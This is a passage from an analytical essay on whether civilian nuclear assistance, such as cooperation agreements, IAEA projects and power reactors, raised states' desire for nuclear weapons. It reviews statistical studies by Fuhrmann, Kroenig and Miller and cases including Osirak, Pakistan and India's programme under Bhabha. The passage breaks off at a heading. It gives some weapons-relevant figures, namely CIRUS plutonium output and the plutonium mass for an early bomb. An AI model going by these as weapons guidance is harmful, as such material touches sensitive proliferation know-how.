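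The histories suggest why sensitive assistance should do more to help states get a bomb than to make them want one. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* covers cases including Soviet transfers to China from 1958 to 1960 and Chinese help to Pakistan in the 1980s. China had started its weapons programme by 1956 and Pakistan in 1972, so both already wanted a bomb when the help came. Kroenig argues that suppliers give such help when it would constrain an enemy. A supplier with that aim has good reason to choose a recipient that intends to build a weapon.

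Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree about the effect of ordinary civilian help, partly because they measured it differently. Kroenig used a yes-or-no variable that becomes "yes" in the first year a country receives help with building a reactor and stays "yes" afterwards. A country with one small research reactor is therefore coded the same as a country with thirty years of training, fuel and power stations. Fuhrmann thought this might explain why Kroenig found no effect. His own running total of agreements captures the difference, but using it assumes that agreements are comparable units.

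### What a count of agreements measures

Counting agreements seems a poor way to measure how much nuclear help a state received. Between 1950 and 2000 Luxembourg received 63 agreements and India 39. Luxembourg has never had a nuclear power station, and its total probably comes from agreements that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, signed on behalf of all its members. Israel and Pakistan, which both built bombs, had no more than 22 agreements each. Israel's most important help came from France between 1958 and 1965, and it was more useful to a weapons programme than any number of exchanges on reactor safety or medical isotopes.

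Governments almost always have to sign an agreement before nuclear trade can begin, so the number a country has signed is a fair guide to whether it was open to help and from how many suppliers. But that number doesn't measure how much help the country received, because an agreement that led to a reactor counts the same as one that led to a few visits.

In the model, every additional agreement also has the same proportional effect, so a country with fifty more agreements than an otherwise identical one would be about 200 times as likely to start a programme. West Germany and Japan were among the largest recipients, and neither appears on either list of weapons programmes. Two exceptions do not refute a claim about probabilities, but the multiplier is very unlikely to hold over the whole range. It is more believable for a country going from five agreements to ten than for one going from fifty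 to a hundred.

Miller reports that Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) similarly found that states that received technical aid related to the fuel cycle from the IAEA were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. But Miller's own study found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue the bomb. These results need not conflict, because a country can have dozens of agreements but no power station, and so gain skills without coming to depend on another country's fuel.

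These data capture demand least well. Fuhrmann writes that help tempts states "to at least explore nuclear weapons", but the dates he used mark the start of a programme, so they leave out a government that commissioned secret studies and then lost interest. Help could also have led to more programmes while demand stayed the same or even fell, if it made the bomb cheap enough. If his estimates are right, they are evidence against the hope that sharing civilian technology would, on balance, lead to fewer weapons programmes. The narrower claim that leaders with reactors want the bomb less could still be true.

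The number of agreements a country signed also doesn't show why it signed them. A government that had already decided it wanted a bomb would have good reason to collect civilian agreements, and its total would then be high because it wanted weapons. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this with a pair of equations, one for help and one for weapons programmes, and still found that help raised the risk of a country starting a programme. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published several replies to his article in the same journal a year later, under the title *Correspondence*.

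## Did help create the demand, or did would-be weapons states seek help?

Fuhrmann estimates that each extra agreement raised the risk of a weapons programme by about 11 per cent. Reverse causation could produce this result even if civilian help had no effect, because governments already interested in a bomb may have signed more agreements than others did. A related problem is selection, in which suppliers choose customers who have some other reason to want weapons, such as a dangerous neighbour that the supplier also fears.

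An invented example shows how strongly agreements can appear to raise demand when they have no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 governments are privately interested in a bomb. A quarter of those 20 start a programme within ten years, whatever help they get, and none of the other 80 do. Sixteen of the interested governments sign many agreements, as do 24 of the others. The group with many agreements then has 40 members and 4 starts, a rate of 10 per cent. The group with few has 60 members and 1 start, a rate of under 2 per cent. The first rate is six times the second only because interested governments were more likely to sign many agreements.

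Reverse causation could even hide a benefit. If help had halved the rate among the interested governments that received it, 2 of the 40 would have started programmes, which is 5 per cent and still three times the rate in the other group. The satisfaction premise would then be true, but the statistics would appear to contradict it. Researchers could detect this if they could sort governments by how much they wanted a bomb, but they cannot observe that.

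### Which states got the help

In his dissertation, Fuhrmann studied which states suppliers helped and found that those pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian technology. So the reverse link exists, but it is harder to say how much of the 11 per cent it explains.

Help that arrived once a programme was under way cannot distort Fuhrmann's estimates for starting one, because he dropped each country's later years from that analysis. It can distort his estimates for getting a first bomb, since a country stays in that analysis until it has a weapon. If a government starts a programme, signs agreements to supply it, and then succeeds, the agreements will appear to have helped even if they contributed little. One of the seven first bombs in those data, Britain's in 1952, owed little to civilian work. Bunn (2001) notes that Britain, the United States and the Soviet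 Union all developed their weapons in dedicated military programmes before civilian nuclear energy existed.

The estimate for starting a programme is weakest in how it treats the period just before the recorded start date. Singh and Way date Iraq's start nine years later than Jo and Gartzke do. If the earlier date is right, using the later one miscounts nine years of purchases for a weapons programme as civilian help that preceded it. Fuhrmann got nearly the same result with both lists of start dates, which is some reassurance. But both lists record steps towards a weapon, and a government may want one, and buy technology with that in mind, for years before it takes a step that anyone notices.

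Libya appears to have wanted nuclear weapons before it received Soviet nuclear help. By most accounts, Muammar Gaddafi's government tried to buy a finished bomb from China around 1970, and Singh and Way date Libya's weapons programme to that year. Soviet nuclear cooperation with Libya, which Fuhrmann's model of supply correctly predicts, ran from 1975 to 1986. If Libya had hidden its early interest better, the Soviet agreement would have counted as a possible cause of the programme.

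*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines why suppliers helped such states. Suppliers favoured allies and countries with a shared enemy, and democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. Fuhrmann found very little sign that worries about proliferation guided any of them. A later example is the 2005 agreement between George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh, which reversed an American moratorium on nuclear trade with India, a country that already had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Fuhrmann thinks Washington wanted help in balancing China.

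Kroenig, who joined Bluth and colleagues in replying to Fuhrmann in 2010, likewise found that suppliers gave sensitive assistance for strategic reasons. Such selection weakens the temptation finding less than a buyer's secret ambition would, because researchers can observe alliances and enemies and control for them. Fuhrmann's controls for danger are rather coarse, though. A state that fears invasion by a much stronger neighbour and a state with an old border quarrel may both count as having a lasting rival, but the first has more reason to want a bomb and probably more suppliers eager to help it.

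Fuhrmann used a pair of equations, one for help and one for weapons programmes, because each may cause the other. The method needs a variable that affects how much help a country gets but is not otherwise connected with whether it wants a bomb. With such a variable, a researcher can in effect isolate the help that was unrelated to the country's interest in a bomb. His own theory of supply suggests that such variables are hard to find. An alliance with a supplier brings help but may also make a bomb unnecessary, and an enemy shared with a supplier brings help but also makes a bomb more attractive. His result survived this test, which gives it some support, but how much depends on how well his variables meet the requirement.

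Selection can also push the estimate down. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) explains the spread of nuclear weapons by the dealings of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", powers that try to stop sales. If thwarters succeed, the governments that most want a bomb get less help than they asked for. In the 1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, which both had weapons programmes, and American pressure ended both deals. Counting only the help states received leaves out what they sought and did not get, and so understates how strongly ambition drove requests.

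### Help from the IAEA

Unlike supplier states, the IAEA has no allies to strengthen or enemies to encircle. Its technical cooperation programme provides experts, equipment and training for projects that member states propose, many of them in medicine or farming. Studying this help therefore removes much of the selection by suppliers. It doesn't remove selection by recipients and may make it worse, since a government that wants to learn about uranium can ask for help with that.

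Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the programme from 1972 to 2000 and looked separately at projects related to the fuel cycle, the steps from finding uranium to dealing with used fuel. Countries that received such projects were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Once Brown and Kaplow accounted for these projects, bilateral help no longer had a statistically significant effect.

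One reading is that the type of help matters more than the amount. Fuhrmann's agreements cover everything from isotopes to power stations, and his total may have been a rough proxy for help involving uranium and plutonium. If so, most of the help given under Atoms for Peace probably did little to encourage weapons programmes. But a study that begins in 1972 leaves out the first two decades of Atoms for Peace, when the United States was training foreign scientists and supplying research reactors in large numbers. It also has few weapons programme starts to analyse, and the two kinds of help tend to go to the same countries. A model therefore has trouble separating their effects, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that bilateral help had no effect.

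A government that already wanted nuclear weapons would request fuel-cycle projects first, so a link between these projects and weapons programmes doesn't show which came first. Separating the years in which governments start programmes from the years in which they continue them helps to tell. If governments with no programme are more likely to start one after receiving fuel-cycle projects, the help may have tempted them. If the link appears mainly among governments that already have a programme, the programme more likely led to the requests.

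Even this separation does not fully settle the question. A government may have secretly wanted the bomb before its programme's recorded start, as with the bilateral agreements. And help to a government that already has a programme can still do harm by sustaining an effort the government would otherwise have abandoned as too slow or too expensive.

Pakistan is one such case. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto committed the country to a weapons programme in January 1972, a month after it lost its eastern half in a war with India. That defeat, rather than any civilian project, gave Pakistan its reason for wanting a bomb. But the IAEA did help Pakistan prospect for uranium on its own territory. Although prospecting is a long way from building a bomb, it mattered because imported uranium usually comes with a promise of peaceful use and inspections to check it. Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so safeguards applied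 only to particular plants and supplies, and ore from its own mines was subject to neither condition.

In the earlier inequality, Bhutto's government already had a high B, the value it placed on having a bomb. Domestic uranium reduced C, the cost of the programme. It also reduced L, what the government stood to lose if others found out, because a foreign supplier could no longer stop the work by withholding ore. Such a project helps a government determined to build a weapon more than one with ordinary civilian plans, which can usually buy uranium on the open market.

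### Osirak

Iraq's purchase of the Osirak reactor from France is the standard example of a government buying civilian equipment to build a weapon. Histories of the deal generally agree that Iraqi officials first asked for a gas-cooled graphite power reactor, the type France had used to make plutonium for its own bombs. France instead offered a research reactor of about 40 megawatts, cooled by ordinary water and fuelled with weapons-grade uranium. Iraq also bought laboratories from Italy where technicians could learn to separate plutonium, although it had no power stations whose used fuel would need such treatment. In September 1975 a Lebanese magazine quoted Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, as calling the French agreement a first step towards an Arab bomb.

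Fuhrmann, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, judged that Iraq "probably intended" to use the reactor, which Israel bombed in June 1981, for military purposes. His model of supply did not predict the French deal or Iraq's agreements with Italy in 1975 and Brazil in 1980. The outlying cases led him to suspect that oil producers found it easier to get nuclear help, but he found no significant support for this when he tested it across all countries. That leaves room for a simpler explanation, that Iraq was working hard to find suppliers. Three countries with no strong strategic reason to help it did so within six years.

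The Iraqi case is less clear than its reputation suggests, however. Iraq had joined the NPT, the reactor was under safeguards, and French technicians were to work at the site, so Iraq would have had trouble making much plutonium there unnoticed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that before 1981 Iraq was drifting towards the option of a weapon without a firm decision to build one, and that the Israeli attack led it to decide. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later led the secret programme, was under arrest at the time of the attack.

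The same history can therefore support either view. If Iraq's weapons programme began in 1973, as Jo and Gartzke have it, the programme bought Osirak, and Fuhrmann's model leaves the purchase out. If it began in 1982, as Singh and Way have it, Iraq received help, was attacked and then started a programme, which is the pattern Fuhrmann says is most dangerous. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, neither date describes Iraq well, because Saddam Hussein had a vague ambition in 1975 but not yet a plan. On that account, civilian help served the ambition and the attack made it definite.

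Even suspicious purchases are a poor guide to a state's intentions. In 1998 Iraq was under a United Nations embargo that still allowed imports of medical equipment. It bought several lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, and asked for 120 extra high-precision switches as spare parts. The same kind of switch can detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany authorised the export of the machines, but the spare switches never arrived. Suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's record, but the American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had not revived its nuclear weapons programme.

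### Does help bring a bomb closer?

The temptation and reverse-causation explanations both rest on the assumption that civilian help is useful to a government that wants a bomb. Some scholars doubt this. Alexander Montgomery argues that foreign assistance often hinders a weapons programme. Much of the skill involved is tacit, so engineers have to learn it by doing the work together rather than from drawings. A government that buys its equipment abroad may end up with incompatible designs from different suppliers and machines its own people cannot repair or adapt.

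Jacques Hymans puts more weight on how governments treat their scientists. In his account, weapons programmes begun since about 1970 have taken longer and failed more often than earlier ones, even though more of the technology was available, because many of the later leaders interfered with the experts they depended on. Civilian cooperation can set such programmes back further, because scientists who dislike working for these governments can use their foreign contacts to leave. Hymans argues that such departures helped hold back Yugoslavia's weapons effort under Tito.

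If they are right, a supplier might do little harm by helping an ambitious but badly run state. But their evidence has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's. Governments with poor laboratories need foreign help more and would probably have been slow without it, so a link between help and delay may only reflect which states asked for help. Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's results on sensitive assistance also conflict with this claim, since countries that received it were several times as likely to get a bomb. Pakistan and Libya both obtained centrifuge technology abroad, Pakistan from designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands and Libya later from Khan's smuggling network. Pakistan used it to make weapons-grade uranium, while Libya, despite many years and plenty of money, said it never enriched any uranium with its centrifuges. Neither case was civilian cooperation, but the contrast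 suggests that the value of help depends on the skill of the engineers who receive it.

Scott Kemp's finding that countries with modest skills could build their own centrifuges also challenges the importance of help. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt a simple design at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960 with few resources. If many countries could do the same, C is already fairly low for a moderately industrial state, and civilian help can reduce it only a little. Most such states would then lack a bomb because they do not want one, and refusing to sell them reactors would do little to prevent proliferation.

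That would shrink the temptation effect without removing it, because a government acts on what it believes a bomb would cost. A government that has never employed nuclear engineers is unlikely to know that a small team could build a centrifuge, and Iraq, Libya and Pakistan all looked abroad for equipment that Kemp thinks a capable state could make at home. Training physicists may tempt a government mainly by giving it people who can tell it that a bomb is feasible.

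## Do countries with nuclear power stations seek the bomb more often?

The agreements Fuhrmann studied and the IAEA's projects include many small kinds of help, such as training courses and exchanges of information. A nuclear power station is a far larger commitment, which costs the buyer a lot of money and occupies its engineers for decades. Miller's 2017 study found no clear sign that countries that built power stations went on to seek nuclear weapons more often than other countries.

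### Which came first

Miller counts a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it has a power reactor running or under construction. He leaves out research reactors. To date the pursuit of weapons, he uses Way's updated version of the Singh and Way list, which marks the start by steps such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no civilian use.

Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states had a nuclear energy programme and never pursued nuclear weapons. They include Japan, Finland, and East and West Germany, which all had threatening neighbours. The number is somewhat inflated, because seven states inherited their reactors when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia or Yugoslavia broke up, and Austria, Cuba, the Philippines and Poland never finished theirs. The other 17 built power reactors and ran them.

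Another 17 states pursued nuclear weapons between 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and 2009. Seven of them had no nuclear energy programme at the time: Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors only after they had started pursuing weapons. The energy programme came first in only five countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

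Only Argentina had a power reactor already running when its weapons programme began, and even that case is disputed, since Hymans argues that Argentina never wanted a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor opened in December 1972, eleven months after its weapons programme began. Iran is a doubtful case too. It began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but work stopped during the war with Iraq, and Way dates the start of its weapons programme to that war.

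### Fifteen starts

These lists don't show how many countries had the chance to start a weapons programme and didn't. Miller therefore calculated the yearly rates at which countries started weapons programmes from 1954 to 2000. He compared a country's reactors in one year with whether it started a programme in the next, which makes it less likely that he counted reactors ordered for a programme already under way. The number of starts and the last row in this table are calculated from his published rates.

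| Power reactors | Country-years | Starts | Chance of starting per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Under construction, none yet running | 188 | 3 | 1.6% |

Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.70). If reactors under construction also count, countries with an energy programme were more than twice as likely as others to start one. That difference is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.10), meaning a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if reactors made no difference.

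The last row shows why the two comparisons give opposite results. Countries still building their first power reactor started weapons programmes at about eight times the rate of countries with no reactor. The data exclude countries while they have a weapons programme, so most countries with a running reactor had finished building it without starting one, and were probably less interested in a bomb. The high rate during construction could reflect temptation, if the new skills and plants made a bomb look feasible, or reverse causation, if governments with a bomb in mind ordered reactors. The rate is based on three programme starts, one of which may be Iran's.

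Moving a single case would reverse the first comparison. If Pakistan's reactor had opened two years earlier, countries with a running reactor would have had two starts instead of one, a rate of about 0.34 per cent against 0.23 per cent for the others. The data could also easily fail to show a large effect. If a running reactor doubled the yearly risk from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent, there would be three starts on average in 592 country-years, but there would still be one or none about a fifth of the time.

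### Allowing for wealth and industry

Countries with power stations are also richer and more industrial than most, and those advantages make a weapons programme easier. Miller allowed for this with a logistic regression, which estimates the chance p that a country starts a programme in a given year:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × R + controls + a curve in time

In the simplest version, R is 1 for a country with a reactor and 0 for one without. The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and a reactor multiplies them by e^b. Miller used three measures of reactors (whether a country had one running or under construction, whether it had one running, and how many it had running) and three sets of controls, giving nine models. He left nuclear cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and NPT membership out of the controls because a power programme might encourage proliferation through them, and including them would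 hide part of its effect.

None of the nine models showed a statistically significant effect at the usual 5 per cent level, and seven of the estimates were negative. The two positive estimates came from the measure that includes reactors under construction. With controls only for time, the estimated odds of seeking the bomb were about 2.7 times as high for countries with an energy programme (p = 0.09). When Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, this odds ratio fell to 1.4, compared with 7.24 for industrial capacity. When he also controlled for military disputes, rivalries, alliances and other political conditions, the estimate for an energy programme turned negative.

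An odds ratio of 1.4 is large enough to matter. It would raise a yearly risk from 0.20 to 0.28 per cent, and the risk over thirty years from about 6 to 8 per cent. Fuhrmann's model gives about the same increase for three more cooperation agreements.

How Iran is coded also matters. Leaving Iran out lowers the estimate in the simplest model from 2.7 to about 2.1, which is no longer close to significant (p = 0.26). Miller thinks this is a good reason to distrust the result, since Iran's energy programme was dormant when its weapons programme began. But if leaving out one country changes the result this much, the data are also too limited to show that reactors are harmless.

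Miller accepts that his tests have limited statistical power because weapons programmes and power reactors are both rare. He argues that this would be a serious worry if his estimates were large and positive but imprecise, but most are small and negative. He adds that researchers have reported more than thirty significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, so it is notable when a factor that most experts expected to matter is not significant.

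His first reply counts against the view that power stations are a strong and common cause of weapons programmes. It does much less to rule out a moderate effect, because a small estimate based on one or four starts can be far too high or far too low. The second reply is weaker. Many of those thirty predictors came from similarly sparse data, and some are probably false, which is more a reason to doubt those findings than to trust a null result.

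### Did power stations help countries finish a bomb?

Miller counted how many countries with weapons programmes acquired a bomb. Of the nine that had a nuclear energy programme in the last year of their weapons programme, four did (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa). Of the eight that had no energy programme that year, three did (China, Israel and North Korea). These rates, 44 and 37.5 per cent, are too close to show a difference.

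North Korea is hard to classify. Its government said it wanted nuclear electricity, but it built its reactors in secret, and satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to them. An international consortium began building light-water reactors there in 2002 but stopped in 2003, three years before the country's first nuclear test. Miller therefore counts North Korea as a country without an energy programme. If he had counted it as having one, the success rate would have been 50 per cent for countries with an energy programme and 28.5 per cent for those without, the pattern critics of nuclear exports would expect.

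Even that gap could easily be due to chance in a group of 17, and it depends on whose list of weapons programmes is used. With Jo and Gartzke's list, countries without an energy programme succeeded more often, regardless of how North Korea is classified. With a list by the political scientist Philipp Bleek, they did so only if North Korea is counted among them.

### Why Miller and Fuhrmann disagree

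Fuhrmann counted nuclear cooperation agreements of every kind, while Miller counted only power reactors on which construction had begun. Even the agreements about nuclear power, which Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* linked to a higher chance of pursuing weapons, do not show that a country had started building a reactor. Miller found 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that had signed such agreements but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003.

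These 24 countries include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven that Miller lists as pursuing weapons without an energy programme. If a country signed an agreement before starting its weapons programme, the case would count towards Fuhrmann's finding that help raises the risk, but Miller would still classify it as a weapons programme begun without an energy programme. For some of the five, such as Libya, the help came after the weapons programme had begun.

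Miller argues that power stations bring more outside scrutiny and a bigger loss if suppliers cut a country off, and that these restraints cancel the technical advantage. Training courses and small research reactors bring skills with much less scrutiny and much less to lose. This explanation fits both sets of results, but so does selection. A government that mainly wants trained people and access to laboratories can get them without building a power station, while one that pays for a power station usually wants the electricity. Countries that finish power stations would then seek weapons less often than countries that only sign agreements, even if the stations had no restraining effect.

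The two findings may not conflict even statistically, since Fuhrmann's estimated range for the effect of one more agreement extends down to zero and Miller's data do not rule out a moderate effect of reactors. On a narrow reading, civilian help may have raised the risk of weapons programmes, but nobody has shown that finishing a power station raised it further.

### What 28 states without a bomb show about demand

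If nuclear electricity satisfied governments, as the satisfaction premise holds, countries with power stations should start weapons programmes less often than similar countries without them. Miller found only that they did not start them significantly more often. His explanation also has little to do with satisfaction. In terms of the earlier inequality, he thinks a power station makes a programme cheaper but makes discovery more likely and more damaging, while B, the value leaders place on the bomb, can stay the same.

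He also names Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Iran as countries with energy programmes that "arguably would have acquired nuclear weapons" without timely intelligence and the threat or use of American sanctions. Germany, Japan and Sweden are among the 28 states that never pursued a weapon. If he is right, some of those 28 governments wanted a bomb, or might have come to want one, and were held back.

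Miller also ran his models with exploration, the stage closest to demand, as the outcome. He found no substantial change, so there is no sign that power stations made governments more or less interested in weapons. Four of the 28 countries explored a weapon: Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Only Romania already had an energy programme when it did so. Sweden's interest in a bomb helped shape its civilian programme, which planners in the late 1940s designed partly to provide plutonium for weapons.

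A country without nuclear weapons can still be close to being able to build them. Miller cites data from Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, and that 15 of these had nuclear energy programmes. He argues that countries with the plants but no weapons cannot start a nuclear war. That is a fair point about danger, but it does not show whether some of them built the plants to keep the option of a bomb.

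### Why critics still see a risk

Both sides of the argument over reactor exports use simple counts. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) notes that more than 30 countries have commercial nuclear power stations while only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and that most countries that sought a bomb built openly military programmes. But seven of those nine have power stations, so more than a fifth of the countries with nuclear power have the bomb, compared with about one in eighty of the rest. Neither count shows causation, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had bombs before they had power stations.

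People also quote Miller selectively. Some supporters of nuclear power said he had found that countries with nuclear power are less likely to begin a weapons programme. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* responded with his figure that their yearly probability of doing so is more than twice as high. That figure is accurate, but it counts reactors under construction and is not adjusted for wealth and industry. The supporters' claim is no more reliable, because it rests on negative estimates that could be due to chance.

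Other critics focus on what a power station makes possible. In the 2014 collection *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski argued that civilian power programmes give "a major leg up" to any country that wants a weapons option. Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, explains in one chapter how quickly a country could turn plutonium from power reactors, including light-water reactors, into its first weapons. Even if few countries have done this, a government that already owns a reactor and used fuel might need much less time to build a bomb after a sudden threat. A study of how often programmes started in the past would provide little evidence of that. But the same book includes Scott Kemp's argument about home-built centrifuges, which weakens the case for treating reactors as the main danger.

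Squassoni (2024), in *New Nuclear Energy*, argues that a larger and more sophisticated energy programme makes it easier to misuse facilities without detection. Miller found the opposite in American intelligence estimates. Squassoni also thinks officials have persuaded themselves that a country that buys only reactors, and makes no fuel, will not become nuclear-armed. Her counterexample is Iran, which never openly bought enrichment equipment but got centrifuge blueprints from Pakistan and supporting technology from China, with many of its purchases made legally. Iran shows that a supplier cannot assume a customer will stop at reactors, but a country without a power station can also use the kind of hidden trade that gave Iran its centrifuge designs.

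Squassoni's other concern is where the next reactors will go. Most of the 28 states in Miller's list are European, and most of those belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact, so they had a nuclear-armed protector. The five countries whose energy programmes came before their weapons programmes were outside both alliances. Many of the countries now interested in nuclear power are more like those five, and Miller himself describes Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as being in unstable regions. An average based largely on protected European countries may understate the risk in these newer candidates.

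In *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link*, Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) cite Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince had made clear his interest in a bomb, as a reason to limit nuclear exports. They were replying to Michael Shellenberger, a campaigner for nuclear power, who had argued that the weapons potential of power stations itself deters enemies and that American exporters should advertise it. They call this "a ridiculous proposal". If buyers did share Shellenberger's view, though, some would be ordering reactors to get some of the deterrence a bomb provides, and electricity alone would not satisfy them.

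### Newer studies

Since 2017, researchers have mostly tried to predict which countries will seek weapons rather than to isolate the effect of power stations. In *Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling*, Kim, Yim and colleagues (2023) argue that reverse causation and correlated explanatory variables weaken earlier studies. They trained a neural network on economic conditions, security threats, fuel-cycle capacity and technical knowledge, and suggest that it may give more robust predictions than older methods. But a network can predict well by using power stations as a sign of wealth or ambition, so good predictions would not show that the stations affected whether countries sought weapons.

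The same limit applies to Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, which found that data on international trade help predict the risk of proliferation. Explosives for signalling were the most useful predictor, followed by certain inorganic chemicals and pumps. Nuclear reactors and their parts were also important but ranked lower.

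Kim, Chirayath and Fuhrmann (2023), in *Assessing Proliferation Risks in New Nuclear Energy Countries*, examine whether trade in small modular reactors, which are meant to be cheaper and easier for new countries to adopt, will contribute to the spread of weapons. They use a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of related events. A later version combines the network with surveys of experts, so its estimates partly reflect what experts already believe about reactors and weapons. There is little recent evidence to check those beliefs against, because the last country to start pursuing a weapon, according to Way's list, was Syria in 2000.

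## Did civilian atomic agencies push for the bomb?

Miller's figures cannot show what happened inside a government between its first reactor and its decision about weapons. Critics of Atoms for Peace often suspect that foreign help built up atomic agencies that then argued for a bomb. If so, that help raised states' demand for the bomb as well as their ability to build one.

### How an agency could become a lobby

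Sagan takes the mechanism from studies of how the United States and the Soviet Union bought weapons during the Cold War. Scientists in a state laboratory favour a new weapon because the work is interesting and brings in money and prestige. They find or create a sponsor in the armed forces, and together they win over politicians by playing up foreign threats and playing down costs. Ministers can seldom check these claims, because the agency employs most of the country's experts. Sagan describes such programmes as "solutions looking for a problem", whose supporters use foreign threats as an opportunity to promote them.

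In the earlier inequality, this lobbying raises B, the value leaders place on a bomb, or lowers their estimate of C, the cost. An agency can also lower the real cost by building plants as civilian projects before any cabinet has discussed weapons.

Sceptics reply that these interests determine details, such as whether a superpower builds 500 or 1,000 missiles, but not whether a country builds nuclear weapons at all. Sagan also concedes that nobody has a good theory of when these coalitions win.

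If a civilian atomic agency created the demand for a bomb, it should have pressed for one when the country's leaders had shown no interest. If it only supplied the option, some leaders should already have had a motive to build one. If it restrained them, it should have refused or stalled while they pressed for a weapon. The strongest evidence comes from cases where the agency's head changed while the foreign threat stayed the same or grew. Private letters are also better evidence than speeches, since officials usually repeat government policy in public.

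### India before the Chinese test

Homi Bhabha began building India's atomic establishment before independence and well before Atoms for Peace. According to Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022), he founded his physics institute in June 1945 with money from a trust set up by his late uncle, the industrialist Dorabji Tata. Sarkar thinks the institute's location in Bombay, about 900 miles from Delhi, helped shield the later nuclear programme from politicians and parliament. Bhabha chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission from 1948. He and his colleagues bought from many foreign suppliers and deliberately kept it unclear which projects were civilian and which could be military.

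Their most useful purchase was CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor that ran on natural uranium and started up in 1960. Canada supplied the reactor and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for inspectors. At a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, CIRUS could make about 13 kilograms in a year of continuous running, and perhaps 9 in practice. An early bomb needed about 6. In 1964 India opened its own plutonium separation plant at Trombay, near Bombay.

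The surviving papers contain conflicting evidence about what Bhabha wanted. Indian files described in the Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* show that he was cautious. In 1960 he advised Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru to make plutonium but not bombs, and he wrote that a Chinese test would have "no military significance". But he also wanted India to be able to answer such a test within a few months, and thought India would need a deterrent if China produced weapons regularly.

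In April 1964, Homi Bhabha sent Lal Bahadur Shastri a British newspaper story claiming that India could make a bomb, and asked whether the government should deny it or keep quiet (Bhabha 1964, *Note, Homi Bhabha to Shri Lal Bahadur Shastri*). But he had told his friend Patrick Blackett, a British physicist, that he hoped to develop nuclear weapons, according to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*. Nehru publicly opposed nuclear weapons, so Bhabha had reason to be more guarded with him than with a friend. Bhabha probably wanted the option of building them well before he argued for it openly.

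### The argument over cost

Nehru died in May 1964, and Lal Bahadur Shastri succeeded him. Abraham and Ramana point out that Bhabha announced on 4 October, nearly two weeks before China's first nuclear test, that India could make a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. The test was widely expected, so he may have been preparing for it, but he made the announcement without waiting for ministers to ask.

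On 24 October, eight days after the test, Bhabha said on the radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost India less than $21 million. The Nuclear Weapon Archive traces his figures to American estimates for explosives used in civil engineering, which were prices in a country that had already built the factories. Sagan notes that Bhabha's total left out reactors, separation plants and the cost of taking scientists away from other work. Shastri's government put the cost at two to four times as much, and Shastri rebuked members of parliament who quoted Bhabha's figure. This is the clearest example of an agency using its expertise to make a bomb look cheap.

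But demand for the bomb was also growing elsewhere. Plimsoll (1964), in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*, a cable from the Australian high commissioner in Delhi, reports two discussions at India's National Defence College. On the day after the Chinese test, 25 per cent of staff and students favoured an Indian bomb. About four weeks later, 75 per cent did. Bhabha's broadcast fell between the two discussions and may have contributed to the rise, but officers may also have needed a few weeks to absorb what China had done.

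The foreign ministry was split. K. R. Narayanan, one of its China specialists, argued that November that India had to build a bomb, while the senior diplomat in Beijing advised against it. Military planners in 1965 still worried mainly about China's conventional forces. The atomic establishment was also divided. Joshi's *Waiting for the Bomb* cites a top-secret memorandum in which the Department of Atomic Energy argued against a strategic nuclear force.

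Shastri gave way a little and let Bhabha start a secret project to bring India within six months of a "peaceful nuclear explosion", supposedly useful for digging harbours or mines. The device is essentially a bomb, but because it was labelled peaceful, Shastri could approve most of the work on one despite opposing nuclear weapons. Raja Ramanna, who directed the project, later wrote that Shastri must have needed great persuasion to agree.

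### Sarabhai stops the work

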